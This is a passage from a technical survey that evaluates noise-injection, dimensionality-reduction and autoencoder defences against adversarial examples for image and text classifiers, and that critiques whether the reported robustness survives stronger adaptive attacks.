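where wₖ is the weight vector of class k in the final layer, and the last term stops the weights from growing without limit. For weights and noise of fixed size, the middle term is largest when each wₖ points along a direction of strong noise. If C is diagonal, this pushes the weight vectors towards the axes. A full covariance lets them point elsewhere and tilts the noise to follow.

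Minimising this objective doesn't necessarily tighten the bound, because the objective omits Δ. If the lower layers make the features ten times larger, the clean margins grow tenfold and the classification loss falls, while the noise term stays the same. But Δ and the bound also grow tenfold. With more than two classes, the objective also counts noise that can't change the answer. The margin between classes j and k depends on wⱼ − wₖ, so noise that raises all the scores by the same amount leaves every margin unchanged, but it increases every term in the sum.

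Eustratiadis and colleagues trained their models only on clean images. They attacked them with ten steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 50 noise draws at each step. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, except on Fashion-MNIST, where it was 0.3.

| Dataset | No defence | Diagonal covariance | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.7% |
| SVHN | 23.5% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
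| Fashion-MNIST | 12.0% | 37.2% | 48.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.3% without the defence and 93.2% with full covariance, compared with about 85% for the adversarially trained networks in the previous section. A defence that beats adversarial training by more than 25 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy would be remarkable, but several of the paper's own results suggest that the attack was too weak.

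One variant trained the network without noise, froze it, and then learned only the noise. It kept 93.1% clean accuracy and had 41.6% robust accuracy. Its weights were those of an undefended network. In the linear model, noise can correct badly misclassified images only if it is large relative to their margins, and noise that large would normally reduce clean accuracy too. So PGD probably found weaker perturbations with the noise on. The noise-off test suggested earlier for PNI could check this.

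Another comes from a comparison of PGD, run with 100 restarts, and the Square Attack:

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| 32/255 | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| 128/255 | 10.5% | 28.6% |

At 8/255, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy 22 points more than a white-box attack did, and an eightfold increase in the perturbation budget lowered accuracy under PGD by only two points. Both are warning signs of gradient obfuscation. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for all five warning signs and found none, but when they tested whether gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones, the only gradient-free attack they used was one that changes a few pixels. The accuracy measured under the Square Attack may be too low. The attack's success rate barely changes with the budget up to 16/255, which could happen if many of its successes were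 chance errors from single noise draws.

### A stronger attack from the same team

Two years later, the same four researchers broke much of their own defence. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that averaging over noise draws at a single image is not enough when the loss is rugged, because the gradient there reveals little about the loss a short distance away. Their attack adds Gaussian noise to the current image to make m nearby copies, computes n gradients with fresh feature noise at each copy, and averages all of them:

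(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(fⱼ(x + ηᵢ), y).

Here fⱼ is the classifier with its j-th noise draw, and ηᵢ is the pixel noise that makes the i-th copy. With m = n = 16, each step uses 256 gradients. The attacker uses the pixel noise only to find a direction and does not include it in the final perturbation.

They retrained each defence on ResNet-18 and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
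|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |

When Eustratiadis and colleagues added smoothing to the 100-step attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy with weight-covariance alignment fell from 39.0% to 10.8%. They conclude that part of the defence's apparent robustness comes from a form of gradient obfuscation. In a separate ten-step test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72.0% under ordinary PGD, 58.4% when the attack averaged over noise draws, 61.1% when it used smoothing, and 53.3% when it did both. Increasing the number of samples of one type, up to 32, did not substitute for the other.

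For comparison, Jeddi and colleagues measured 43.9% for plain adversarial training on the same architecture, under a much weaker attack. The smoothed attack therefore removes the evidence that aligned noise outperforms adversarial training. It does not completely settle whether aligned noise helps, since nobody in these tests ran it on an adversarially trained network without noise, and 37.6% is far above the undefended network's 3.9%. The evidence for Learn2Perturb is also weaker now. Learn2Perturb had seemed to keep most of its advantage when Jeddi and colleagues averaged gradients over a short attack, but most of that advantage disappeared when the attack took more steps.

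### Noise shaped by measured feature changes

Preble and colleagues take the shape of the noise from data instead of learning it along with the weights. They measure how attacks displace the features at one layer, freeze the network up to that layer, and retrain the head on clean images with noise added to their features. The noise has the covariance of the measured displacements, rescaled to a fixed average variance per feature.

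The reason for copying the displacements follows from gᵀCg. Let d be the displacement that an attack causes, and suppose that its average over images is close to zero. Then C = E[ddᵀ], and

gᵀCg = E[(g·d)²],

which is the mean squared change that the recorded attacks make to the margin. Retraining on this noise therefore penalises exactly the sensitivity that those attacks exploited. The goal is the opposite of weight-covariance alignment, since the head should end up with a small gᵀCg.

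In the two-dimensional example, the noise has variance 1.8 along the direction of the recorded attacks and 0.2 across it. If the classes are equally far apart in both directions and the head initially gives each direction a weight of 0.5, gᵀCg is 0.5. When the weights must add up to 1, gᵀCg is smallest, at 0.18, with a weight of 0.1 along the attack direction and 0.9 across it. A displacement of 1.5 along the attack direction then lowers the margin by 0.15 instead of 0.75, but the same displacement across it lowers the margin by 1.35. The head is therefore safer only if small changes to the pixels can't easily move the features across the attack direction. Retraining can't make such movement harder, because the lower layers are frozen.

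In the experiments on Fashion-MNIST, shape mattered a great deal. With noise at the second layer and a budget of 0.10 (presumably in ℓ∞, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1), accuracy under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, was 54% with full covariance, 37% with diagonal covariance and 26% with identity covariance. At a budget of 0.16 and an average noise variance of 2 per feature, the results were:

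| Attack | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The advantage of full covariance was largest against the iterative gradient attacks. Against the Square Attack, diagonal noise did nearly as well, so most of the gain against this attack doesn't depend on correlations between features.

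The best shape also depended on the layer and on the strength of the attack. Noise in any of the first three layers worked better than noise in the last two. Identity and diagonal noise tended to do better than full covariance noise against weak attacks, and in the first layer they beat it against both weak and moderate attacks. Preble and colleagues suggest that a full covariance matrix may overfit when the attack is weak because it has many more parameters. Stronger noise helped more against white-box attacks, while weaker noise was usually better for natural changes such as blur or rotation.

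Noise shaped by a covariance measured on one adversarial attack also protected against others, which suggests that the attacks push the features in similar directions. Noise shaped by a natural change mostly helped only with that same change, but the effect could be large. On motion-blurred images, accuracy was 64% with noise shaped by motion blur, 29% with noise that had a diagonal or identity covariance, and 30% with no noise.

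Shaped noise still lowered clean accuracy. Preble and colleagues take this as a sign that they haven't found the ideal shape, which would have as little variance as possible perpendicular to the decision boundary. Modelling the noise on attacks conflicts with this ideal. Attacks move features towards the boundary, so the noise has much of its variance in the direction that lowers accuracy most, at least until the head has adapted. The retraining curves are consistent with this explanation. With covariances taken from attacks, the loss stayed higher for full covariance than for diagonal or identity noise, but with covariances taken from natural changes, the three were almost the same.

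They repeated the test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding noise after its first block. Full covariance again beat the other shapes at the best noise strength, which was an average variance of 1 for a perturbation budget of 4/255 and an average variance of 4 for a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew. The test used four training runs for each setting, and PGD was the only attack.

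It is unclear how much of the robustness would remain against an adaptive attacker. The paper's appendix lists the attacks by name and budget, but it doesn't mention averaging gradients over noise draws or establish whether the attacker made the test perturbations against the noisy network or the original one. If the attacker used the original network, the noise had been fitted to the very displacements it was then tested against, which is the easiest case for the defence. If the attacker used the noisy network, single-draw gradients would have weakened the attack, and AutoPGD would also have had to adjust its step size using noisy loss values. The figures are therefore upper bounds on white-box robustness. They support the claim that the noise's shape matters under these attacks, but the ranking could change under averaged or smoothed gradients.

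Attacking the retrained network with its noise switched off would test more directly whether the head has learned to ignore the dangerous directions. Even without a stronger attack, the method is less robust than the usual baseline, adversarial training. Under PGD at a budget of 0.10, shaped noise at the second layer had 57% robust accuracy, compared with 74% for a network trained with 80% adversarial images.

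## Semantic components, and reducing and restoring dimensions

A defender can extend shaped noise by keeping only a few directions of feature space, adding noise along those, and discarding the features' components along the others. The defender hopes that the kept directions identify the object and that most of an adversarial perturbation lies in the discarded ones.

### How the pipeline works

The network computes D features z = h(x), and an encoder reduces them to k < D numbers. These may be the coordinates of z along k fixed directions or the outputs of a trained network. Ideally, each of the trained network's outputs describes a property that a person could name, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. The defender adds noise to the k numbers, a decoder maps the result back to D features, and the head classifies them.

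In the linear case, the whole operation is

z′ = U(Uᵀz + ξ),

where the k columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, Uᵀz gives the coordinates of z along them, and ξ is Gaussian noise with strength σ in each coordinate. Defenders often choose the directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those in which the clean features vary most about their mean. The noise in z′ has covariance σ²UUᵀ, so it is zero in every discarded direction.

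Restoring the original size adds no information, because z′ depends on the input only through the k noisy numbers. If the first layer of the head multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, a smaller layer with weights WU computes the same output directly from the k numbers. The defender restores the original size to reuse a pretrained head, which expects D inputs, without retraining it.

### A large saving in noise that may not matter

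*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the usual argument for reduction, which is that perturbations have more room in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a defender keeps 32 directions in a layer with 512 features, and 60% of a perturbation's squared length lies outside the kept subspace. Reduction removes that 60%, leaving the perturbation with √0.4, or about 63%, of its original length.

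The drop in noise looks much larger. With σ = 0.5, noise in all 512 dimensions has an expected squared length of 512 × 0.25 = 128, while noise in 32 dimensions has only 8. This figure is the same whether the defender adds the noise before or after the linear reduction. *DeepInvert* (2026), a paper on recovering information from obfuscated language-model embeddings, proves that projecting independent noise from H dimensions to K keeps K/H of its expected squared length. Here that is 1/16 of 128, which is again 8.

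But the 120 units of squared length that disappear were mostly harmless. Let g again be the gradient of the margin with respect to the features. Noise in all directions gives the margin a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, as before, while noise in the subspace gives it one of σ‖Uᵀg‖. Only the part of g outside the subspace makes the second smaller than the first. For ‖g‖ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a clean margin that stays at 0.5 after reduction, the linear model gives:

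| Share of g's squared length inside the subspace | Standard deviation of the margin | Single noisy draw is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 84.1% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 86.8% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 94.3% |

The noise has an expected squared length of 8 in every row. In the first row, clean accuracy is the same as with noise in all 512 dimensions. In the other rows it is higher, but the defender could get the same improvement without reducing dimensions by lowering σ to 0.45 or 0.32. The table also doesn't account for the effect of discarding part of g, which removes any clean signal in those directions and may shrink the margin.

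The first row is probably closest to common practice. Training a classifier spreads the classes apart in feature space, so the directions of greatest variance tend to be those that separate the classes. With ten classes and a linear head, all the margins together depend on at most nine directions, and a 32-dimensional subspace can contain them all.

### Aiming inside the subspace

An attacker who knows U can avoid the directions that the defender will discard. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attacker can perturb the features directly by a vector of length 1, and that g has length 1 with 40% of its squared length inside the subspace. Without reduction, the best perturbation is −g, which lowers the margin by 1. With reduction, the same perturbation lowers the margin by only 0.40, but one of length 1 along the part of −g inside the subspace lowers it by 0.63.

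A test with the first perturbation would therefore overstate the share of the damage that reduction removes, giving 60% instead of 37%. Reduction also shrinks the noise in the margin to 63% of its former size, so the attack is as strong relative to the noise as it was without reduction. If g lies entirely inside the subspace, reduction does not weaken the attack.

The attacker can find this direction by backpropagating through the whole pipeline, which replaces g with UUᵀg, a vector inside the subspace, and can average over draws of ξ as with any other feature noise. The same attack works on a nonlinear encoder and decoder if both are differentiable. The defender can vote over many draws of ξ to obtain a certified radius, but that radius bounds changes to the k numbers and still has to be translated into a bound on changes to the pixels.

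### What remains after most of a perturbation is gone

Reduction can fail even against an attacker who knows nothing about it, because a small remainder of a perturbation can be enough to fool the classifier. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* by giving the defender an unrealistic advantage. They attacked a 152-layer network with 79% clean accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images, then removed part of each perturbation directly, leaving the original image untouched. They used no random noise.

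Under the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 11%. Removing half of the perturbation at random hardly changed this, and removing 80% raised it only to 17%. The linear model explains why, since if the attack shifts a margin from 1 to −9, removing 80% of the shift still leaves the margin at −1. A fifth of a perturbation of size 8/255 should reduce accuracy about as much as a full perturbation of 1.6/255, and Niu and colleagues measured accuracies of 16.4% and 11% at full perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255.

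They did a similar test inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into features and then reconstructs it. They subtracted the features of the clean image from those of the attacked one and set randomly chosen parts of the difference to zero. Removing a quarter of the difference barely improved accuracy under PGD. Removing three quarters raised it to about 48%, still 31 points below accuracy on clean images.

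Which part of the perturbation remains matters more. Niu and colleagues also split perturbations into four frequency bands of equal size. Under PGD at 8/255, removing any one band left accuracy at 2% or less, but removing three and keeping only fine diagonal detail restored it to 70%. A real defence could not do this, because the removed bands also contain most of the image. Still, the result shows that the share of a perturbation removed is a poor measure of a defence. A better measure is how far the remainder can still move the margin, and an attacker who knows the defence will choose a perturbation whose remainder moves the margin as far as possible.

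### Disentangled codes and FM-Defense

Principal components rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, whereas semantic methods try to find codes that do. A representation is disentangled if each code controls one property of the image without affecting the others. For a handwritten digit, one code might set the thickness of the stroke and another the tilt.

The usual tool is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each code. During training, the decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn at random from the distributions these define. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and codes whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. To make the codes more independent, the loss can also penalise the difference between their joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions.

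Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation*, use such codes to detect attacks. Their method, FM-Defense, first finds the normal range of each code on clean images. For a new image, it varies one code at a time, at random within that range, and decodes and classifies 100 versions of the image per code. The share of versions that keep the original image's label measures the image's stability. If this share falls below the threshold for any code, the method treats the image as suspicious. It then rejects the image or, if the share is close to the threshold, classifies a reconstruction from a second autoencoder.

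FM-Defense therefore adds random values to semantic components at test time, but it uses the resulting instability to detect attacks instead of averaging it out. This detects attacks that barely succeed, because random variation often undoes a change that leaves the margin just below zero. An image pushed well past the boundary looks as stable as a clean one. Two of the three attacks in the paper, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest change that alters the label. The third was the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The attacker targeted only the original classifier and knew nothing about the detector or the second autoencoder.

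On MNIST, with one threshold for all codes, detection involved a steep trade-off:

| Stability threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 75% | 81% |
| 30% | 85–93% | 75% |
| 85% | 99.9% | 13% |

On MNIST, the method detected nearly 100% of adversarial images but also flagged most clean ones. The second autoencoder corrected most of these false alarms, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.3%. But at a strict threshold almost every image reaches the second stage, so the result depends more on reconstruction than on varying the codes. Wang and colleagues also count a rejected adversarial image as a success, so their final accuracy of about 99% is not comparable with robust accuracy. On photographs of faces, a threshold of 90% separated all the attacked images from the clean ones, again with an attacker unaware of the defence.

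### FBGAN

In *Featurized Bidirectional GAN* (FBGAN), Bao, Liang and Wang (2018) replace every input with a reconstruction from semantic codes before classifying it. They train an encoder E and an image generator G on clean, unlabelled images, against a third network trained to distinguish real pairs of images and codes from generated ones. An extra loss term requires the codes to be recoverable from the generated image, which discourages codes with no visible effect. The prediction for an input x is C(G(E(x))), where C is an unchanged classifier. FBGAN adds no random noise at test time.

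The compression is drastic. In the defence experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each image of 784 pixels became one choice among ten categories and eight continuous numbers. Reconstruction from so few codes lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.6% on MNIST and from 91.2% to 82.2% on Fashion-MNIST. These are some of the robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset and attack | FBGAN, attacker knows only C | FBGAN, attacker knows everything | Adversarial training at 0.3 |
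|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 90.9% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one step, 0.3 | 41.0% | 49.2% | 74.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, 0.1 | 76.9% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 58.8% | 44.2% | 68.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, FBGAN's accuracy under PGD at 0.1 was 26 points lower when the attacker knew the defence. Even the white-box figures are probably too high. For that test, Bao and colleagues rounded the category code to a single choice and clipped the continuous codes. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD gets no useful signal through the category code, which matters most for the class. On Fashion-MNIST, the one-step attack at 0.3 did less damage when the attacker knew more. This is a warning sign of gradient obfuscation, although the rounding may also have changed the defence itself. The baseline's accuracy under PGD rises from 61.8% to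 68.1% when the perturbation budget triples, which is another warning sign.

FBGAN did worse on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), where the backgrounds vary. Bao and colleagues used four category codes and 128 continuous ones, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.4%. Accuracy was 71.5% against PGD at 0.05 when the attacker knew only the classifier. They report much worse white-box accuracy than on the two simpler datasets. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, questions whether the method would scale to large datasets.

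### Autoencoders in front of a classifier

An autoencoder can compress an image into numbers that need not correspond to anything a person could name. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, used two autoencoders in sequence. They trained the first, a denoiser, to turn both clean and attacked MNIST digits into clean ones, and the second to compress its input. A new classifier took the compressed numbers directly, so the second stage did not restore the original size. They trained the denoiser on perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.25, not on random noise.

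With 80 compressed dimensions, the cascade averaged 96.27% accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.5 under the same one-step attack. In this setting, which the paper calls semi-white-box, the attacker knew the training data and the classifier's architecture but not the defence. The undefended network averaged 13.76% in the same setting and had 98.00% clean accuracy.

The denoiser alone averaged 95.55%, so compression added less than one point. Compression alone averaged 51.09%. Under ℓ2 attacks, the cascade was no better than the denoiser.

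The cascade's average fell from 96.27% to 79.88% when the perturbations came from a different architecture, even though the attacker knew less. This is probably because the denoiser had trained on perturbations from the first architecture and had learned their particular pattern. If so, the 96.27% measures how well the denoiser recognises familiar perturbations.

The same group later tested attackers who knew the defence. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, give these accuracies for CIFAR-10, where PGD had an ℓ2 budget of 0.25:

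| Defence | Clean | C&W, unaware of the defence | C&W, aimed at the defence | PGD, aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.44% | 6.29% | 6.29% | 39.47% |
| Denoiser | 88.59% | 87.80% | 7.35% | 57.00% |
| Compression | 84.66% | 84.29% | 8.87% | 57.30% |
| Cascade | 84.66% | 84.27% | 9.01% | 61.97% |

C&W sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so its success against the cascade is unsurprising. The gap between 84.27% and 9.01% shows how little can be learned from testing with an unaware attacker. Under PGD, which does limit the perturbation, the cascade scored 22 points higher than no defence but lowered clean accuracy by about six points. That limit was half of RobustBench's usual 0.5 for this dataset, and the comparison did not include adversarial training.

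For CIFAR-10, Mahfuz and colleagues enlarged the compressed image to its original size so that they could reuse all the classifier's layers except the first, which they retrained. On the smaller datasets, they trained a new classifier for the compressed input.

Since each defence fails on its own, they suggest choosing at random, for each input, among the four defences and no defence. The fourth defence feeds the denoiser's compressed codes directly to a new classifier. A C&W attack aimed at the cascade left accuracy at roughly 80% to 90% when the defender used one of the other options. But if the defender makes a fresh choice each time among five equally likely options, each attempt has a 20% chance of being run against the cascade, so an attacker can again succeed by repeating the same perturbation.

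### Autoencoders between layers

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, moved the autoencoder into the feature space. Their classifier, a VGG16 network followed by fully connected layers, sorted breast-tissue images into cancer and non-cancer. They trained an autoencoder on the outputs of VGG16 and inserted it before the fully connected layers, without changing the original weights. They added no random noise. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a closely related iterative attack.

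Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, add the clean accuracies:

| Position of the autoencoder | Clean accuracy | Existing adversarial images corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – |
| Between VGG16 and the later layers | 82.4% | 60.4% |
| Same position, codes not restored | 82.1% | 64.3% |
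| Before the network | 70.0% | 70.5% |

Placing the autoencoder among the features reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 15.1 points when it was placed at the input. The third row comes from a new head trained directly on the compressed codes. It did about as well as the version with restoration, as expected if restoration adds no information.

The correction rates are less impressive than they look because, with only two classes, a disturbance that made the network answer at random would correct half of the adversarial images, though it would also ruin clean accuracy. All the images in the last column had fooled the network before the defence was added. When the researchers attacked the defended networks, they found new adversarial images. They judged the defence by whether people could see the changes, which were sometimes visible, and did not measure robust accuracy at a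 fixed perturbation budget.

### A learned subspace for text

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply linear reduction and restoration to the final features of BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify text. They found that clean features and the changes caused by attacks each occupied a low-dimensional subspace, with little overlap. Projecting attacked features onto the main directions of the clean ones corrected many errors. As in the linear example, this can work only if the margin's gradient has parts outside the clean features' subspace. The overlap was also measured on attacks that did not take the projection into account.

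In the full method, two trainable linear layers replace the fixed projection. The first reduces the features to r numbers and the second restores them. The loss combines the restoration error with a penalty on statistical dependence between the features the layers keep and those they discard. Zheng and colleagues also use adversarial training, but they add no random noise.

They tested the defence against three attacks that query the defended model and change words or characters. One, TextFooler, replaces influential words with synonyms until the predicted class changes. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% with the defence, compared with 5.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 34.7% for the best method based only on adversarial training. Clean accuracy on IMDB was 92.3%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. It fell from 94.7% to 93.8% on AG News and from 92.1% to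 91.3% on SST-2, a set of short film reviews.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the projection, but their own tests of the separate parts suggest otherwise. These are accuracies under TextFooler:

| Version | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |
| No projection | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Projection, no dependence penalty | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
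| Projection, no adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |

(The paper's main results give 46.3% for the full method on SST-2, so one of the two figures probably has its digits reversed.) Projecting the features through a few dimensions did little without the dependence penalty. It added 6.6 points on IMDB and 4.1 on AG News, and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on SST-2. The penalty then added between 12 and 37 points.

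The method worked best with five to ten dimensions. Adding a nonlinear step to the two layers lowered accuracy under attack, for example from 28.8% to 18.4% with ten dimensions on SST-2. None of the three attacks uses gradients computed through the projection, so it is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who deliberately changed the features inside the learned subspace.

### Sparse principal components

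Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, ask which k directions are best to keep. They reduce the dimensions of the input pixels rather than of hidden features, and feed the result to a small network without restoring the original dimensions or adding noise. Each of their sparse components uses about 5% of the pixels, whereas an ordinary principal component uses nearly all of them.

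For two classes and a linear head with weights u, they derive an exact condition. If W is the reduction matrix and m the clean margin, no perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the prediction as long as

m > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Here Wᵀu is the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels, after the reduction. The condition therefore already assumes an attacker who aims inside the subspace.

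Sparsity helps because an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by up to ε, and a sparse component adds up fewer of those changes. A component of length 1 with equal weights on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights of 1/28, so an attack can change its value by up to 28ε. If the component uses only 39 pixels, the largest change is about 6.2ε. The smaller change is an advantage only if the sparse components still separate the classes about as well, since m may shrink too.

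For ℓ2 attacks, the Euclidean length ‖Wᵀu‖₂ replaces the sum, and the argument is weaker because a component of length 1 can change by at most ε however many pixels it uses. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also shrinks the relevant norms here, but they define each component to have length 1. Under that constraint, perpendicular components such as those of ordinary PCA already have the smallest possible worst-case effect on the reduced vector.

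The experiments fit this difference. Under the one-step attack on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under 40-step PGD and an iterative attack with momentum. Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the two types did about equally well until the perturbations grew larger. Sparse components had a clearer advantage under ℓ2 attacks when the task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and the norm argument does not explain this advantage. Under the Square Attack, the two types differed only slightly.

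According to the paper, clean accuracy is nearly identical with sparse and ordinary PCA components. The reduction is linear and deterministic, so PGD can use exact gradients, which makes these results easier to trust than those for noisy defences. But the paper compares sparse components only with ordinary PCA. Accuracy with sparse components on MNIST fell to about 70% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, whereas Bao and colleagues measured 94.0% for adversarial training under PGD at 0.3.

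### Recent work that does add noise

Very little work from 2024 to 2026 adds Gaussian noise to semantic components or between reducing and restoring dimensions. The closest match is *Robust Image Classification* (2024), which places an autoencoder in front of a VGG16 classifier and adds Gaussian noise to its compressed codes before decoding. The stated purpose is to help the autoencoder learn a smoother code space. The autoencoder trains on adversarial images from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, with the clean images as targets, so any benefit of the noise is mixed with the benefit of learning to undo known attacks. The evaluation measures the classifier's accuracy on adversarial images before and after the autoencoder processes them, but does not test attacks that target both networks together.

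Other recent studies cover parts of the idea. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reconstructs images from several levels of codes and tests this defence with AutoAttack. It includes optional random noise and reports a benefit from it on only one of its tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) examines networks with a variational bottleneck, which, like a VAE, compresses features into randomly drawn codes. It points out that an attacker can make the encoder itself produce the codes of a different image.

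*Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (2024) adds noise to individual neurons instead of semantic components, choosing only the neurons that matter least for the answer. For an 18-layer network with noise on 90% of its neurons, it reports 82.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy 6 to 9.5 points above earlier noise methods under PGD and two other gradient attacks. If the chosen neurons really are unimportant, the noise barely changes the margin, so the gain in robustness must come from training or from a weakened attack.

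Reduction can help against random disturbances without helping against chosen ones. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that PCA makes classifiers trained with privacy-preserving noise more robust to random perturbations of their features, but these perturbations are not aimed at the directions PCA keeps. To test whether noise between reduction and restoration protects against an attacker, researchers would have to compare identically trained networks with reduction alone, noise alone, both and neither. They should set the noise strengths so that the margin has the same standard deviation in each noisy network, since equal values of σ would favour reduction whenever it discards part of the gradient. The attacker would follow gradients through the encoder and decoder, averaged over the noise.

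## Noise against attackers who can only query the model

An attacker who can only query the model has no gradients, so they must infer how to change an image by comparing the model's outputs, often for two nearly identical images. Noise too weak to stop a white-box attack can still make these comparisons unreliable, and it reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

### How a query attack chooses its next step

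Score-based attacks read the model's class scores, from which the attacker can compute the margin m(x). In a random search such as the Square Attack, the attacker proposes a small random change, queries the changed image and keeps the change if the margin falls. Other attacks estimate the gradient. NES, short for natural evolution strategies, queries many random directions u with a step size τ and averages

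[ (m(x + τu) − m(x)) / τ ] u.

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class. They typically look for a direction in which the class changes close to the original image. RayS, for example, first checks whether a new direction changes the class at the shortest distance found so far. If it does, RayS uses a binary search to find the distance at which the class changes in that direction.

Suppose a good step lowers the margin from 2.00 to 1.95. If noise lowers the first answer by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1, the attacker sees a rise from 1.80 to 2.05 and rejects the step. Other draws of the noise make the attacker keep a step that raised the margin. In a binary search, one wrong label sends the attacker into the wrong half of the interval.

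### Noise on the input

Two teams proposed this defence in 2021, adding the noise to the pixels. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, to every query and called the method Small Noise Defense. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.5%, and the average success rate of six attacks with 20,000 queries fell from 87.9% to 10.0%. Noise of this strength changed the predicted class for only 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images but about 25% of the images that four decision-based attacks queried, because those attacks query images close to the decision boundary.

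Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the strength of this defence depends mainly on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step size. They derived an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and it grows with this ratio. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the attack is slower, but their experiments showed the same trend. They also found that attackers can counter the defence by taking larger steps. When the step size in NES equalled the noise strength, at 0.01, almost every attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded. But steps that are too large make the gradient estimate inaccurate.

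Qin and colleagues then tuned both the step size and the number of answers averaged per image, to give each attack its best result. These are the shares of attacks that failed on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES failed | Square Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 12% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy images, then noise, σ = 0.05 | 92.4% | 52% | 38% |
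| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and noise, σ = 0.05 | 87.4% | 84% | 73% |

Noise gave ordinary networks little protection against tuned attacks. It worked much better on networks trained in a way that let them tolerate more noise, and it raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under the Square Attack by 23 points.

### The randomized feature defence

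Nguyen and colleagues instead add noise inside the network, at one or more chosen layers, and draw new noise for each query. Their method needs no retraining. They assume that small noise leaves the mean output unchanged, so inputs that mislead the original network still mislead the noisy one, and the attacker has to find them.

Their theorem concerns the chance that the attacker misjudges a step. Let s be the true change in the margin and e the error that the noise adds to the observed change. In the linear model, both are Gaussian with mean zero. The error comes from two independent draws, one for each query, so the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is

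r = Var(e) / Var(s) = 2σ²‖∇_z m‖² / (τ²‖∇ₓ m‖²),

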